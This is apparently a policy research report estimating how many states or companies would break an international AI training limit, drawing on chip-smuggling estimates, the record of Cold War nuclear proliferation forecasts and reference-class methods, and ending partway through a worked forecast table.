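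The combined estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only two-thirds, and most of the growth in capacity came from smugglers moving to more powerful chips.

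Other estimates are close to this one. CNAS (2025), reporting on a study by a Washington think tank, gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because the analyst built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its vendor method from the same study.

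The detection rate is the weakest input to the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI puts its median at about 25%, but gives the 90% range as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. It chose that median partly because about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. The smuggling estimate therefore depends on its own reference class, and the choice of class matters a great deal because a detection rate of 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

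### How many actors were involved?

In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, and its reporters spoke to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and its reporters spoke to 11. C4ADS (2024) and the *New York Times* together identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese entities that had bought restricted chips since the controls began.

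Epoch AI's 25% is a share of the volume, most of which belongs to two cases, and the chance of finding a particular buyer could be much higher or lower. A forecaster therefore can't divide those 12 buyers by 25% and conclude that there were 48. The buyers also shouldn't be counted as pursuers of frontier AI, because a university with a few dozen chips has not broken any limit on AI research, and a seller wants the profit.

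Plans to buy restricted chips are weaker evidence of pursuit than purchases. Bloomberg found 39 planned Chinese data centres whose permit documents specified about 115,000 restricted chips, according to the website 3DTested. An operator that names a chip in a permit application has considered buying it, but may not have tried to. *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge*, a report by the commercial intelligence company Strider, counts more than 250 AI data centres in China's planned national network. Dividing 39 by 250 gives an unreliable estimate (16%) of the share of operators that tried to buy restricted chips, because the two lists may not cover the same sites and one company can own several data centres.

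Some of the demand for computing capacity is met lawfully. INF Tech, a Chinese start-up, rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Jakarta from the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, in a deal worth about $100 million. Tom's Hardware reports that the deal appears to comply with the controls. INF Tech should be included in a count of Chinese companies with access to the chips, but not in a count of violations. Epoch AI's estimates leave out all rentals of this kind.

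Changes in the rules also moved buyers between the two counts. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the controls, and China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that traders smuggled more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between then and July. No comparable figure exists for the months before the ban, so this one doesn't show how much the ban changed smuggling. Epoch AI's model can't show that either, because it assumes that the biggest vendors sold more during the ban.

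The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the later American decision to allow sales of the more powerful H200 helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and has not slowed China's effort to make its own chips. So lawful purchases may reduce smuggling without reducing the number of companies able to train a frontier model.

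The chip controls are also an imperfect guide to a treaty because selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so most of the legal risk falls on people abroad. If China joined and enforced a treaty, sellers and buyers there would face legal risk too, and fewer would take part. The smuggling record is more relevant to countries outside a treaty and to governments that protect their own violators.

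Chip smuggling is also weak evidence of a wish to build superintelligence. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry and services, not artificial general intelligence. If he is right, most of the smuggled chips are for ordinary commercial use, and the attempt share for superintelligence is far lower than the volume of smuggling suggests. But policymakers could change their minds. A government would sign a treaty like MIRI's only if it had come to believe that superintelligence was possible and extremely powerful, and that belief would also give it a motive to cheat.

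### Cost and visibility by route

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions. New chips are the easiest to track, because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to track, as the smuggling record shows, and a file of stolen model weights is harder still.

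The numbers of actors in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, and the routes overlap, so nobody should add them up.

| Route | Capable actors | Cost | Visibility | Legal position today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 7–14 companies; two governments, perhaps more later | Billions of dollars | High: large data centres and chip orders | Lawful |
| Matching one later | Up to about 50, limited by skilled staff | Hundreds of millions of dollars, and falling | Moderate, and lower as projects shrink | Lawful with lawfully obtained chips |
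| Adapting an open model | Thousands | Up to about $500,000 for chips | Very low | Mostly lawful |
| Stealing weights | Perhaps 10–20 states; unknown number of groups | Unknown, but probably far below the cost of training | Low | Illegal in most countries |
| Copying through outputs | Mostly the same actors as for matching | Access fees, plus the cost of training | Low to outsiders; the developer may notice | Breach of the developer's terms |

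Training a frontier model costs about as much as Iraq's nuclear programme did and leaves similarly large traces. Adapting an open model costs less than a small biological weapons programme and is at least as easy to hide. A secret AI system may also be worth more to its owner than a secret bomb, because it can do research, write software or break into computers without anyone knowing it exists.

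## How accurate were past forecasts of proliferation?

In the 1950s, American officials and scholars began predicting how many states would get nuclear weapons. Most of the dates they forecast for have passed, and comparing their predictions with what happened shows how far a similar forecast for AI might be wrong, and in which direction.

### The warnings of 1963

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them at the time. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the warning to a secret memorandum Kennedy received from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. He thought many others could follow, because the cost of acquiring them might fall to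 between a half and a fifth of its 1963 level.

By the end of 1973 there were two new nuclear states: China, which tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel, which most historians think had built its first weapons by the late 1960s. McNamara's number was four times the actual count. India tested a device in 1974, which brought the total number of nuclear states to seven by the end of the decade. If Kennedy meant the total, his range was two to nearly four times the actual number. If he meant new nuclear states, as *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reads him, it was five to eight times the actual number.

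In his memorandum, McNamara also rated how much each government wanted the bomb. The table shows the eight states he thought could test one within ten years.

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built weapons |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Never built one |
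| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |

Lavoy and Yusuf both name Australia and South Africa among McNamara's eight states, in place of Canada and Italy. On that list, four of the eight eventually built weapons, instead of three. But the table that Lavoy reproduces gives no timetable for Australia and leaves out South Africa. Four months after that table, American intelligence agencies named the same eight states as it did.

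China and Israel were the only two of the eight with both a short timetable and a motivation above "moderate", and the only two with weapons by 1973. McNamara therefore had the information to make a much better forecast than he did, and Kennedy didn't mention motivation.

That June, the intelligence agencies estimated in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) that a state with the necessary industry could make one or two small bombs a year for $140–180 million up to the first test, and $20–30 million a year after that. They estimated that a programme making 15 to 30 bombs a year would cost $600–700 million before its first test. The National Security Archive puts the $180 million figure at a little under $1 billion in 2005 prices. The agencies concluded that eight states could afford an operational nuclear force within ten years, but that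 political and military considerations would probably matter more than money or skill.

The agencies underestimated some states' interest. They expected Israel to try to build a bomb but thought only China had started a weapons programme, whereas Jo and Gartzke date Israel's programme from 1955. The agencies also doubted that a Chinese test would lead India to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke date India's from 1964, the year China tested. In a new estimate that year, the agencies gave India a better than even chance of building a bomb, but wrongly concluded that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided whether to build one, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

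### Forecasts before and after 1963

Yusuf's history of six decades of forecasts finds that they were, overall, far too pessimistic. Independent experts overestimated proliferation more than intelligence agencies did. Forecasters had listed most of the countries that built the bomb as suspects, but they often got the dates wrong. The table includes some of the clearest cases. Its outcomes are the number of states that had tested or built a weapon.

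| Forecast | What it predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could make bombs within five years | Two of them had done so by 1965 |
| McNamara, 1963 | Eight new nuclear states by 1973 | Two |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s | Seven by the end of 1979 |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear states by 1995 | Eight, after South Africa had disarmed |
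| US intelligence, 1966 | Only India likely to go nuclear in the next several years | India tested in 1974 |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive | Two of them built weapons |

The National Planning Association, an American research group, based its forecast mainly on industrial and technical indicators. Its figure may have been a correct estimate of how many countries could build a bomb, since a country that could build one but chose not to doesn't disprove it. It is a mistake to read the figure as a forecast of how many countries would build one.

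Experts also revised their forecasts after surprising tests. Beaton, a British writer, had argued in 1962 that the right incentives could persuade capable states not to build nuclear weapons. After China's test, he predicted far more nuclear states than before. India's test in 1974 made experts pessimistic again, and three years later Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five possible chains of countries arming in response to one another. One chain ran from India and Pakistan through Iran and the Arab states to Israel, and possibly on to Brazil and Argentina. Some of the first links did occur, with rivals starting programmes within a few years of each other in the 1970s, but none of the chains got much further.

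Other forecasts underestimated how soon a country would get the bomb. An American intelligence report in August 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one five days later. A forecaster can therefore overestimate how many actors will obtain a technology while underestimating how quickly the most determined one will get it.

### Possession and pursuit

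All these outcomes concern possession, not pursuit. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, at least eight states outside the original four had a weapons programme at some point between 1963 and 1973: China, Israel, India, Taiwan, South Africa, South Korea, Pakistan and Iraq. McNamara's total of eight was almost exactly right as a forecast of pursuit, but he got many of the countries wrong. Iran, Argentina and Brazil started programmes later in the 1970s. Adding these three and the original four to the eight gives 15, the bottom of Kennedy's range.

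The CIA's 1975 list improves most when judged by weapons programmes rather than completed weapons. It named Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Only Pakistan and South Africa built weapons, but Jo and Gartzke record programmes in seven of the ten, and Libya was later found to have had one too. The list missed Iraq, North Korea, Romania and Yugoslavia, and five of the programmes it correctly identified had already started.

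Jo and Gartzke count some programmes on little evidence, so a stricter dataset would give lower totals. Even so, much of the apparent overestimate came from forecasters assuming that states that tried to build nuclear weapons would succeed.

### Why did the forecasts run high?

Yusuf attributes the early forecasts to experts treating technology as the cause of proliferation and paying too little attention to intent. He quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country able to build atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. Canada was already a counterexample. The CIA reported in 1963 that Canada could easily have a weapons programme and "has remained out by choice".

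This criticism applies less to the secret forecasts than to the public ones. The agencies called the inhibitions against starting a programme "formidable" in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961). Miller's comparison showed that about three-quarters of the agencies' judgements in those years were correct. Much of the exaggeration came from politicians and commentators who treated lists of capable states as forecasts of future nuclear powers.

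The other explanation is that the forecasts were self-defeating, because they alarmed governments into preventing what they predicted. Lavoy describes how fear of a proliferation crisis led the Kennedy administration to seek a ban on most nuclear tests and to propose a joint NATO nuclear force, which would give West Germany less reason to build its own nuclear weapons. In his view, President Johnson then slowed the spread considerably by making nonproliferation a priority. Some forecasters hoped to prevent the spread they predicted. In the mid-1960s, a presidential committee advised that a major American effort could stop or slow it (State Department, *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*).

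Only a policy adopted because of a forecast can make that forecast self-defeating. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and NATO had protected Canada and Italy for years. Both restraints were in place before McNamara wrote his memorandum, so a careful forecaster should have allowed for them. The joint NATO force never came into being. States also kept starting programmes at the old rate until 1984, which doesn't fit the claim that Johnson's policies quickly reduced attempts.

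Sweden is a better example of a self-defeating forecast. The CIA wrote in June 1963 that the Swedish government would face growing pressure to decide whether to build a bomb if other states kept acquiring nuclear weapons and a test ban looked unlikely. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial test ban that summer, and Sweden never built a nuclear weapon. Sweden's motives were mixed, though, so the timing alone can't show that the treaty was the deciding factor.

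The two explanations probably apply to different forecasts. Most of the states that McNamara wrongly expected to build weapons had little interest in them, which suggests that he mistook capability for intent. Most of the states on the CIA's 1975 list had programmes but gave them up or failed, so outside pressure, such as the American guarantee to South Korea, could have contributed much more to that forecast's error than to McNamara's.

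Researchers could test this in government archives. Self-defeat can explain a state's restraint if cabinet papers show ministers citing an American threat or promise that resulted from a forecast, but not if they show that the state lost interest before the United States acted. Researchers could also compare states that Washington pressed hard with equally interested states that received less attention. Forecasts that never reached policymakers would be useful too, because they could not have changed policy. If those forecasts were just as high as the ones policymakers saw, the main fault was in the forecasting.

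Forecasts of the Soviet arsenal suggest that alarm also contributed to overestimates. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. It had four, a gap that nonproliferation policy can't explain.

Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers have shared a view of the nuclear past and future, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm". If he is right, their forecasts were not independent, so their agreement was weak evidence that the forecasts were correct.

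### Statistical models

A statistical model can avoid some of these habits, but it has few cases to learn from. Jo and Gartzke's data contain 24 programme starts in about 7,700 state-years at risk. A model that always predicted "no start" would be right 99.7% of the time and would never identify a new programme. A useful test is to fit the model to part of the record, predict the remaining cases, and check whether the predictions are better than those from the base rate alone.

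Even the base rate can fail such a test, as the pre-1985 rate would have if applied to later years. A more complex model could include rivalry, alliances, industry and trade, but dividing 24 starts among half a dozen possible causes leaves about four for each. With so few cases, a model can easily fit the past by coincidence.

Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation*, an essay from 2020 that publishes its data and code, uses a simpler approach. It ignores causes and models the time between one state's first nuclear test and the next state's. After the first American test in July 1945, eight more states tested in 74.8 years:

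74.8 / 8 ≈ 9.3 years per new state

The gaps between new nuclear states were about 4, 3, 7, 5, 10, 5, 19 and 8 years. The first four average 4.8 years and the last four 10.5, but a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 21% of the time even if the true rate had never changed. The model therefore gives 79% weight to a constant rate and 21% to a changing one. It forecasts a 40% chance of at least one new nuclear state by 2025 and a 94% chance by 2093, with a median of about seven by 2093.

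Eight events are too few for a precise estimate. If the rate has been constant, a 90% interval for the average gap between them is about 5 to 19 years. In Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation/Simulating nuclear proliferation*, allowing more complicated trends lowers the chance of any new nuclear state by 2093 from 94% to 73%, with an 80% prediction interval of 0 to 15 new states. The data also depend on a judgement about Israel, which has never announced a test. The model dates Israel's first test to 1979, when a satellite detected a flash over the ocean. The data exclude South Africa because it built bombs without testing one.

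No new state had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 2025. That result had a 60% chance under the model, so it is hardly evidence against it. The time since North Korea's first test in October 2006 is now 20 years, longer than any of the eight completed gaps. At a constant rate of one new state every 9.3 years, a gap at least that long has about a 12% chance.

The same method would have produced a more accurate forecast than Kennedy's. By March 1963, three states had followed the United States in 17.7 years, or one every 5.9 years. At that rate, a forecaster would have expected about three more by the end of 1979, for a total of seven, which was the actual number. Part of this success was luck. Repeating the calculation just after China's test in October 1964 gives a rate of one new state every 4.8 years. Over the 55 years to April 2020, that rate implies more than eleven new states, nearly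 three times the actual number of four.

### Forecasts by panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various subjects made predictions and tried to change one another's minds. Among other things, they predicted how many countries would have at least one nuclear warhead. The table gives the median prediction for each group and for the public, who were surveyed separately.

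| Group | People answering | End of 2024 | End of 2030 | End of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 36 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Nuclear experts | 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Experts on catastrophic risks in general | 4 | 9 | 9.83 | 12 |
| Other experts | 13 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Public | 480 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

Every group correctly forecast nine nuclear states for 2024, but the question was easy because nine countries already had weapons and the deadline was about two years away. A forecast of no change would have scored just as well. The answers for 2030 are more informative, because at least half of the superforecasters expected ten or more nuclear states by then. If new states kept appearing at the historical average of one every 9.3 years, there would be a 58% chance of at least one more between late 2022 and the end of 2030, so the superforecasters' answer was close to what that rate implies.

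Forecasters disagreed most openly about base rates on another question, the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon. Some counted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as two events in 77 years, and others counted them as one. Some excluded the Second World War because they considered it exceptional, which gave a base rate of zero. One team reported that the choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

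Some forecasters applied the "rule of three" to the 77 years without an event, dividing three by the number of years to get an upper limit of about 3.9% a year. One event in 77 years gives an average of 1.3% a year, and two give 2.6%. The superforecasters' median was 4% for the whole period to the end of 2030, well below either average. They put the chance of a use that killed more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024 at 1.5%, and the four nuclear experts who answered put it at 2%. No such attack occurred, but one non-event is too little evidence to tell which of two such similar forecasts was better.

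*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the same institute. The median expert gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, a question that is still open. Many of the 2022 superforecasters implied that a tenth nuclear state by 2030 was as likely as not. If Iran's chance is only 25%, all other countries together must have a chance of about 33% to bring the overall probability to 50%. That is possible, but it shows why forecasters should check estimates for individual states against their forecast of the total.

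The study also lists a 2005 forecast in which 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that would happen four times in five if 20% were the correct probability. Judging the accuracy of such panels would require dozens of resolved questions with independent outcomes.

### How much should a forecaster adjust for AI?

The prominent Cold War forecasts based largely on capability overestimated the total number of nuclear states by a factor of about two to four, and the number of new nuclear states by a factor of roughly four to eight. The right correction for an AI forecast therefore depends on whether it covers all actors or only new ones.

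If a forecast assumes that every actor able to pursue a restricted AI capability will try, dividing the total by two to four is a reasonable first correction. This is the same as assuming that 25–50% of capable actors will try, the range the nuclear record already suggested. If a forecaster has already applied such a share, dividing again would count the correction twice. The forecasts of 1963 and 1975 give little reason to reduce the expected number of attempts further. They were more wrong about which states would try and how many would succeed.

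The correction may not transfer to AI. The nuclear forecasts were mostly American, covered one technology, and influenced one another, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there are forecasts. A company that improves its ordinary commercial models may also approach a restricted capability without ever deciding to pursue it, whereas Canada could run reactors for decades without getting any closer to a bomb than it wanted. The cost of matching a given AI model may also fall much faster than the cost of a bomb did, so a forecast that starts too high could become too low within a few years.

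Because forecasts can be self-defeating, it is harder to judge how much to correct for past errors. If American policy helped keep down the number of nuclear states, an AI forecast should be reduced by as much only if governments make a comparable effort. McNamara considered the spread of nuclear weapons both with and without a test ban. An AI forecaster can likewise give one number if governments enforce a restriction and another if they don't, so that later readers can score the forecast against the policy that was adopted.

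## How should a forecaster choose and combine reference classes?

Nuclear weapons provide the best data on how many capable actors pursue a restricted technology, but scholars disagree about whether AI is similar enough for those data to help. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI and compared their uses of the analogy with critics' objections to it.

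Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from its early years, but private companies lead AI development. Software and chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and AI is developing faster. Governments also have no shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

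Hatz replies that most of these works use the analogy in ways that don't depend on a close likeness. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures, and cite old proposals to show that radical ones can be taken seriously. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Someone drafting an AI treaty can learn from that rejection without assuming that chips are similar to uranium.

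This is a fair defence of the analogy, but it doesn't cover forecasting. A base rate carries over only if the actors in both cases face similar choices, and Hatz says the analogy's other uses don't require that similarity. The sample also favours the analogy, because Hatz left out works that discussed it without examining a nuclear case or recommending anything for AI. The review was therefore unlikely to find many scholars who think the analogy is useless.

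The critics' list does help a forecaster decide which way to adjust a nuclear share. Three of its points raise the share: AI's commercial value gives more actors a reason to exceed a limit, its low visibility makes punishment less likely, and disagreement about its dangers weakens any norm against trying. The role of companies could move the share either way, because a company has no enemy to deter but its managers can go to prison.

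### Analogies that pass for base rates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks people often claim the authority of the outside view for much weaker methods. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists methods he had heard people call by that name, including using reference classes, extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The evidence that forecasters benefit from the outside view comes from reference classes, so it doesn't show that the other methods work. He recommends that people stop using the term and name the method they mean.

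A reviewer of the post agreed that people should be more specific but thought permanently banning the term went too far, since people misuse plenty of useful words. Kokotajlo called this milder position sensible but stood by his own. His distinction between a reference class and an analogy matters more to a forecaster than whether the term is banned. An analogy can rest on a few loosely similar cases, but a reference class needs more cases and a closer resemblance. By that standard, the nuclear record is a small reference class, and heritable genome editing, where one team is known to have started a pregnancy, is an analogy.

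He also objects to averaging several methods with weights chosen by intuition, which he says forecasting research does not support. Anyone who combines reference classes for AI has to do something similar, because there are no data for estimating the weights. The forecaster can at least publish the weights and show how much the forecast changes under different ones.

Being free to choose a reference class also lets people pick one that supports their view, even when they use real records. Someone who thinks an AI treaty is hopeless could point out that perhaps 70% of capable states had chemical weapons in 1989, and predict that 14 of 20 actors would pursue the restricted capabilities. A supporter of the treaty could cite the 9% of all states that pursued nuclear weapons and predict that two would. A forecaster can guard against this by choosing the classes before calculating their shares,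 giving a reason for each one, and letting someone with the opposite view nominate another.

### Technologies that nobody pursued

Even an honest forecaster will tend to choose reference classes poorly, because technologies come to mind more easily when somebody has broken the rules on them. He Jiankui's edited embryos made headlines around the world, but newspapers don't report when a year passes and nobody tries to build a forbidden device.

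Suppose there are 30 restricted technologies. 40% of capable actors pursued each of the first ten, and nobody pursued the other twenty, so the average share is 13%. A forecaster who remembers all ten of the first group but only five of the second will calculate an average of 27%, twice the true figure.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for forgotten cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists candidates it has not examined, including nanotechnology and the use of nuclear explosives in construction.

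According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research on it. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. In both cases, social norms seem to have been a strong deterrent, especially where regulators enforced them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers without permission could have lost its standing in medicine.

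But it isn't clear that anyone was tempted. Much of the benefit of an earlier vaccine would have been lives saved, which a drug company can't charge for. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture. Restraint can also end abruptly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

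Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, declined to develop or abandoned a technology. Many still need analysis. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as dangerous, so their abandonment is weak evidence of restraint.

Neither list can supply a base rate, because both leave out the technologies that people went on to pursue. Combining them with a list of broken rules wouldn't fix this, because the share of broken rules would depend on how hard each compiler had searched. A fair sample would start from the restrictions, such as every activity banned by a given set of treaties, and only then check who attempted those activities.

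*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* is by someone who investigated AI Impacts' three cases, and it cites them as proof that existing institutions can achieve long pauses. It also argues that stopping people from inventing something is much easier than stopping an existing technology from spreading. A treaty like the one MIRI drafted would face the harder task, because companies have already exceeded its training limit. A forecast about such a limit should therefore give some weight, but not much, to technologies that nobody pursued.

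### Does reference-class data change forecasters' minds?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports one of the few attempts to give forecasters several reference classes for a question about AI. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, some of whom had worked for the Defense Department or the CIA, took part in a three-hour online workshop. The organisers asked them to suppose that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States had built an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project had built and acquired it.

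The participants first gave their own estimates and reasons. They then saw one another's answers, along with data on 35 American innovations in five overlapping classes. After a discussion, each participant gave a final estimate, and they did not have to agree.

| Reference class | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering projects | 63% |
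| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI systems | 23% |

Participants could also use an online tool to weight the classes. With equal weights, the tool gave 59% (90% interval 21–88%). This is higher than the plain average of 52% because the tool used a regression to estimate the effect of belonging to each class.

The average final answer was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Eight of the eleven participants wrote that the reference-class data led them to raise their estimates, but the changes were fairly small. The participants' first answers predicted about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

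That 90% shows that the participants went on disagreeing about as much as before. It doesn't by itself show that the data had little effect, because if every participant had raised their answer by twenty points, the first answers would still have predicted the last ones perfectly. The workshop also had no comparison group, and participants saw the data and one another's answers at the same stage, so nobody can separate the two influences.

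Another question offers a rough comparison. Participants put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a government project at 46%, while the reference classes implied 77%. The organisers hadn't yet calculated that figure, so participants didn't see it before forecasting. Forecast and base rate differed by 31 points here, compared with 25 points on the question where participants had seen the data. The questions differ, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the impression that people adjust only slightly towards a base rate they are shown.

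Participants may have been right to hold back, because a project that costs 0.1% of national income used to need a government, and several AI companies now spend on that scale. Participants also gave a 4% chance to the government taking over a company's project midway. None of the 35 innovations had happened that way, but an outcome missing from 35 cases can still have a chance of several percent.

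### Counting 48 states as ten observations

A forecaster who doubts that the nuclear record applies to AI can keep its share but give it less evidential weight. The standard tool is the beta-binomial model. It treats the attempt share as unknown and spreads belief over its possible values, with the spread depending on how many past observations the forecaster counts. If q is the share in the reference class, s is the number of observations counted and C is the number of capable AI actors, then

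expected attempts = C × q

standard deviation = √[C × q × (1 − q) × (s + C)/(s + 1)]

Suppose that 17 of 60 capable states pursued nuclear weapons, a share of 28%. Applying that share to 20 AI actors gives an expected 5.7 attempts. The standard deviation is 2.3 if the forecaster counts the states as 60 observations. Counting them as only ten observations raises it to 3.3 but does not change the expected number.

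The 60 states count as only ten observations for two reasons. Rival states started programmes in response to one another, so their decisions were not all independent, and even a perfect nuclear record might not apply to AI. No formula gives the right discount, so the choice of ten is a judgement.

The figure of 60 was only an illustration. Stoll counted 48 states with the necessary industry, and dividing Bleek's 17 pursuers by that count gives a share of 35%. If that share is given the weight of ten observations, it implies an expected 7.1 attempts among 20 actors, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

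Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, checked Stoll's list against known programmes and found that it left out North Korea in 1992, although the country had already taken plutonium-bearing fuel from its reactor. Jo and Gartzke's measure rated North Korea less capable than Trinidad and Tobago in 2001, five years before the first North Korean test. Sagan also shows that people have misquoted ElBaradei's figure of 40 countries, which referred to countries with the know-how to make a weapon if they could get the nuclear material. Adding a few missing states to Stoll's 48 would barely change the share, but Sagan's check is worth copying because a list of capable actors is wrong if it omits someone who is already trying.

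The 35% covers more than sixty years, so a forecast for ten years needs ten-year shares instead.

### A worked forecast

If an agreement like MIRI's draft took effect, with the United States and China among its members, how many states or companies would pursue training above its limit within ten years?

The first input is the number of capable actors. The looser list has 14 companies at or near the frontier, and the American and Chinese governments could each run a project. Four more governments might become capable within the decade, which would bring the total to 20. The strict list of seven companies plus the same two governments would make nine, while the supply of skilled staff suggests a maximum of about 50. The number also depends on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body adjust the limits as training methods improve, and each reduction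 would leave more actors able to break them.

The second input is a ten-year share from each reference class. For nuclear weapons, the twelve programmes that states started between 1968 and 1984 give 17% if 48 states were capable. States started none from 1985 to 2002. Counting that as half a start, a common way to avoid an estimate of exactly zero, gives 0.8%. For biological weapons, the rate before 1986 gives 3.5% if half of all states were capable. Spyware gives 33%. Nobody has counted the medical practices that could have sold stem-cell treatments, so the forecast uses 7%, a middle value between the earlier illustrations of 3% and 15%. Technologies that nobody is known to have pursued get a nominal 1%. The forecast omits chemical weapons because every state on the strict biological list also sought them and would be counted twice.

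The correction for unseen attempts uses the earlier detection probabilities of 0.8 for nuclear programmes and about 0.5 for biological ones. It uses about 0.9 for spyware, because British intelligence knew of slightly more buyers than Carnegie did. The count of clinics needs no correction because clinics advertise.

Adjusting for cost and visibility takes more judgement. A project could exceed the limit by running only 1,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders could find most facilities of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners did nothing to hide them. If the owners did try to hide them, inspectors could not rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would draw about 13. Some 500 data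 centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a project of that size would not stand out by its power draw. Computing per watt also improves about 1.6-fold a year, so the same computing capacity would need about a tenth of the power after five years.

Inspectors would have other ways to find a project, such as tracking chip sales or talking to staff. But a violator will look for gaps, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts a verification system's chance of catching a violation at roughly that of its weakest part. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be discovered and to attract foreign pressure. Licensed AI data centres might have a similar effect.

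On balance, AI projects look somewhat easier to hide than nuclear ones, and a hidden model is worth more to its owner than a hidden bomb, so the forecast multiplies the nuclear odds by 1.5. It leaves the biological odds unchanged, assuming that AI's higher cost and greater usefulness roughly cancel out. It cuts the spyware odds to a quarter because governments could buy spyware cheaply and usually lawfully, and it halves the clinic odds because a clinic could add stem cell treatments at little cost or risk.

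| Reference class | Ten-year share | After correcting for unseen attempts | Odds multiplied by | Adjusted share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1968–1984 | 17% | 22% | 1.5 | 29% | 40% |
| Nuclear, 1985–2002 | 0.8% | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 15% |
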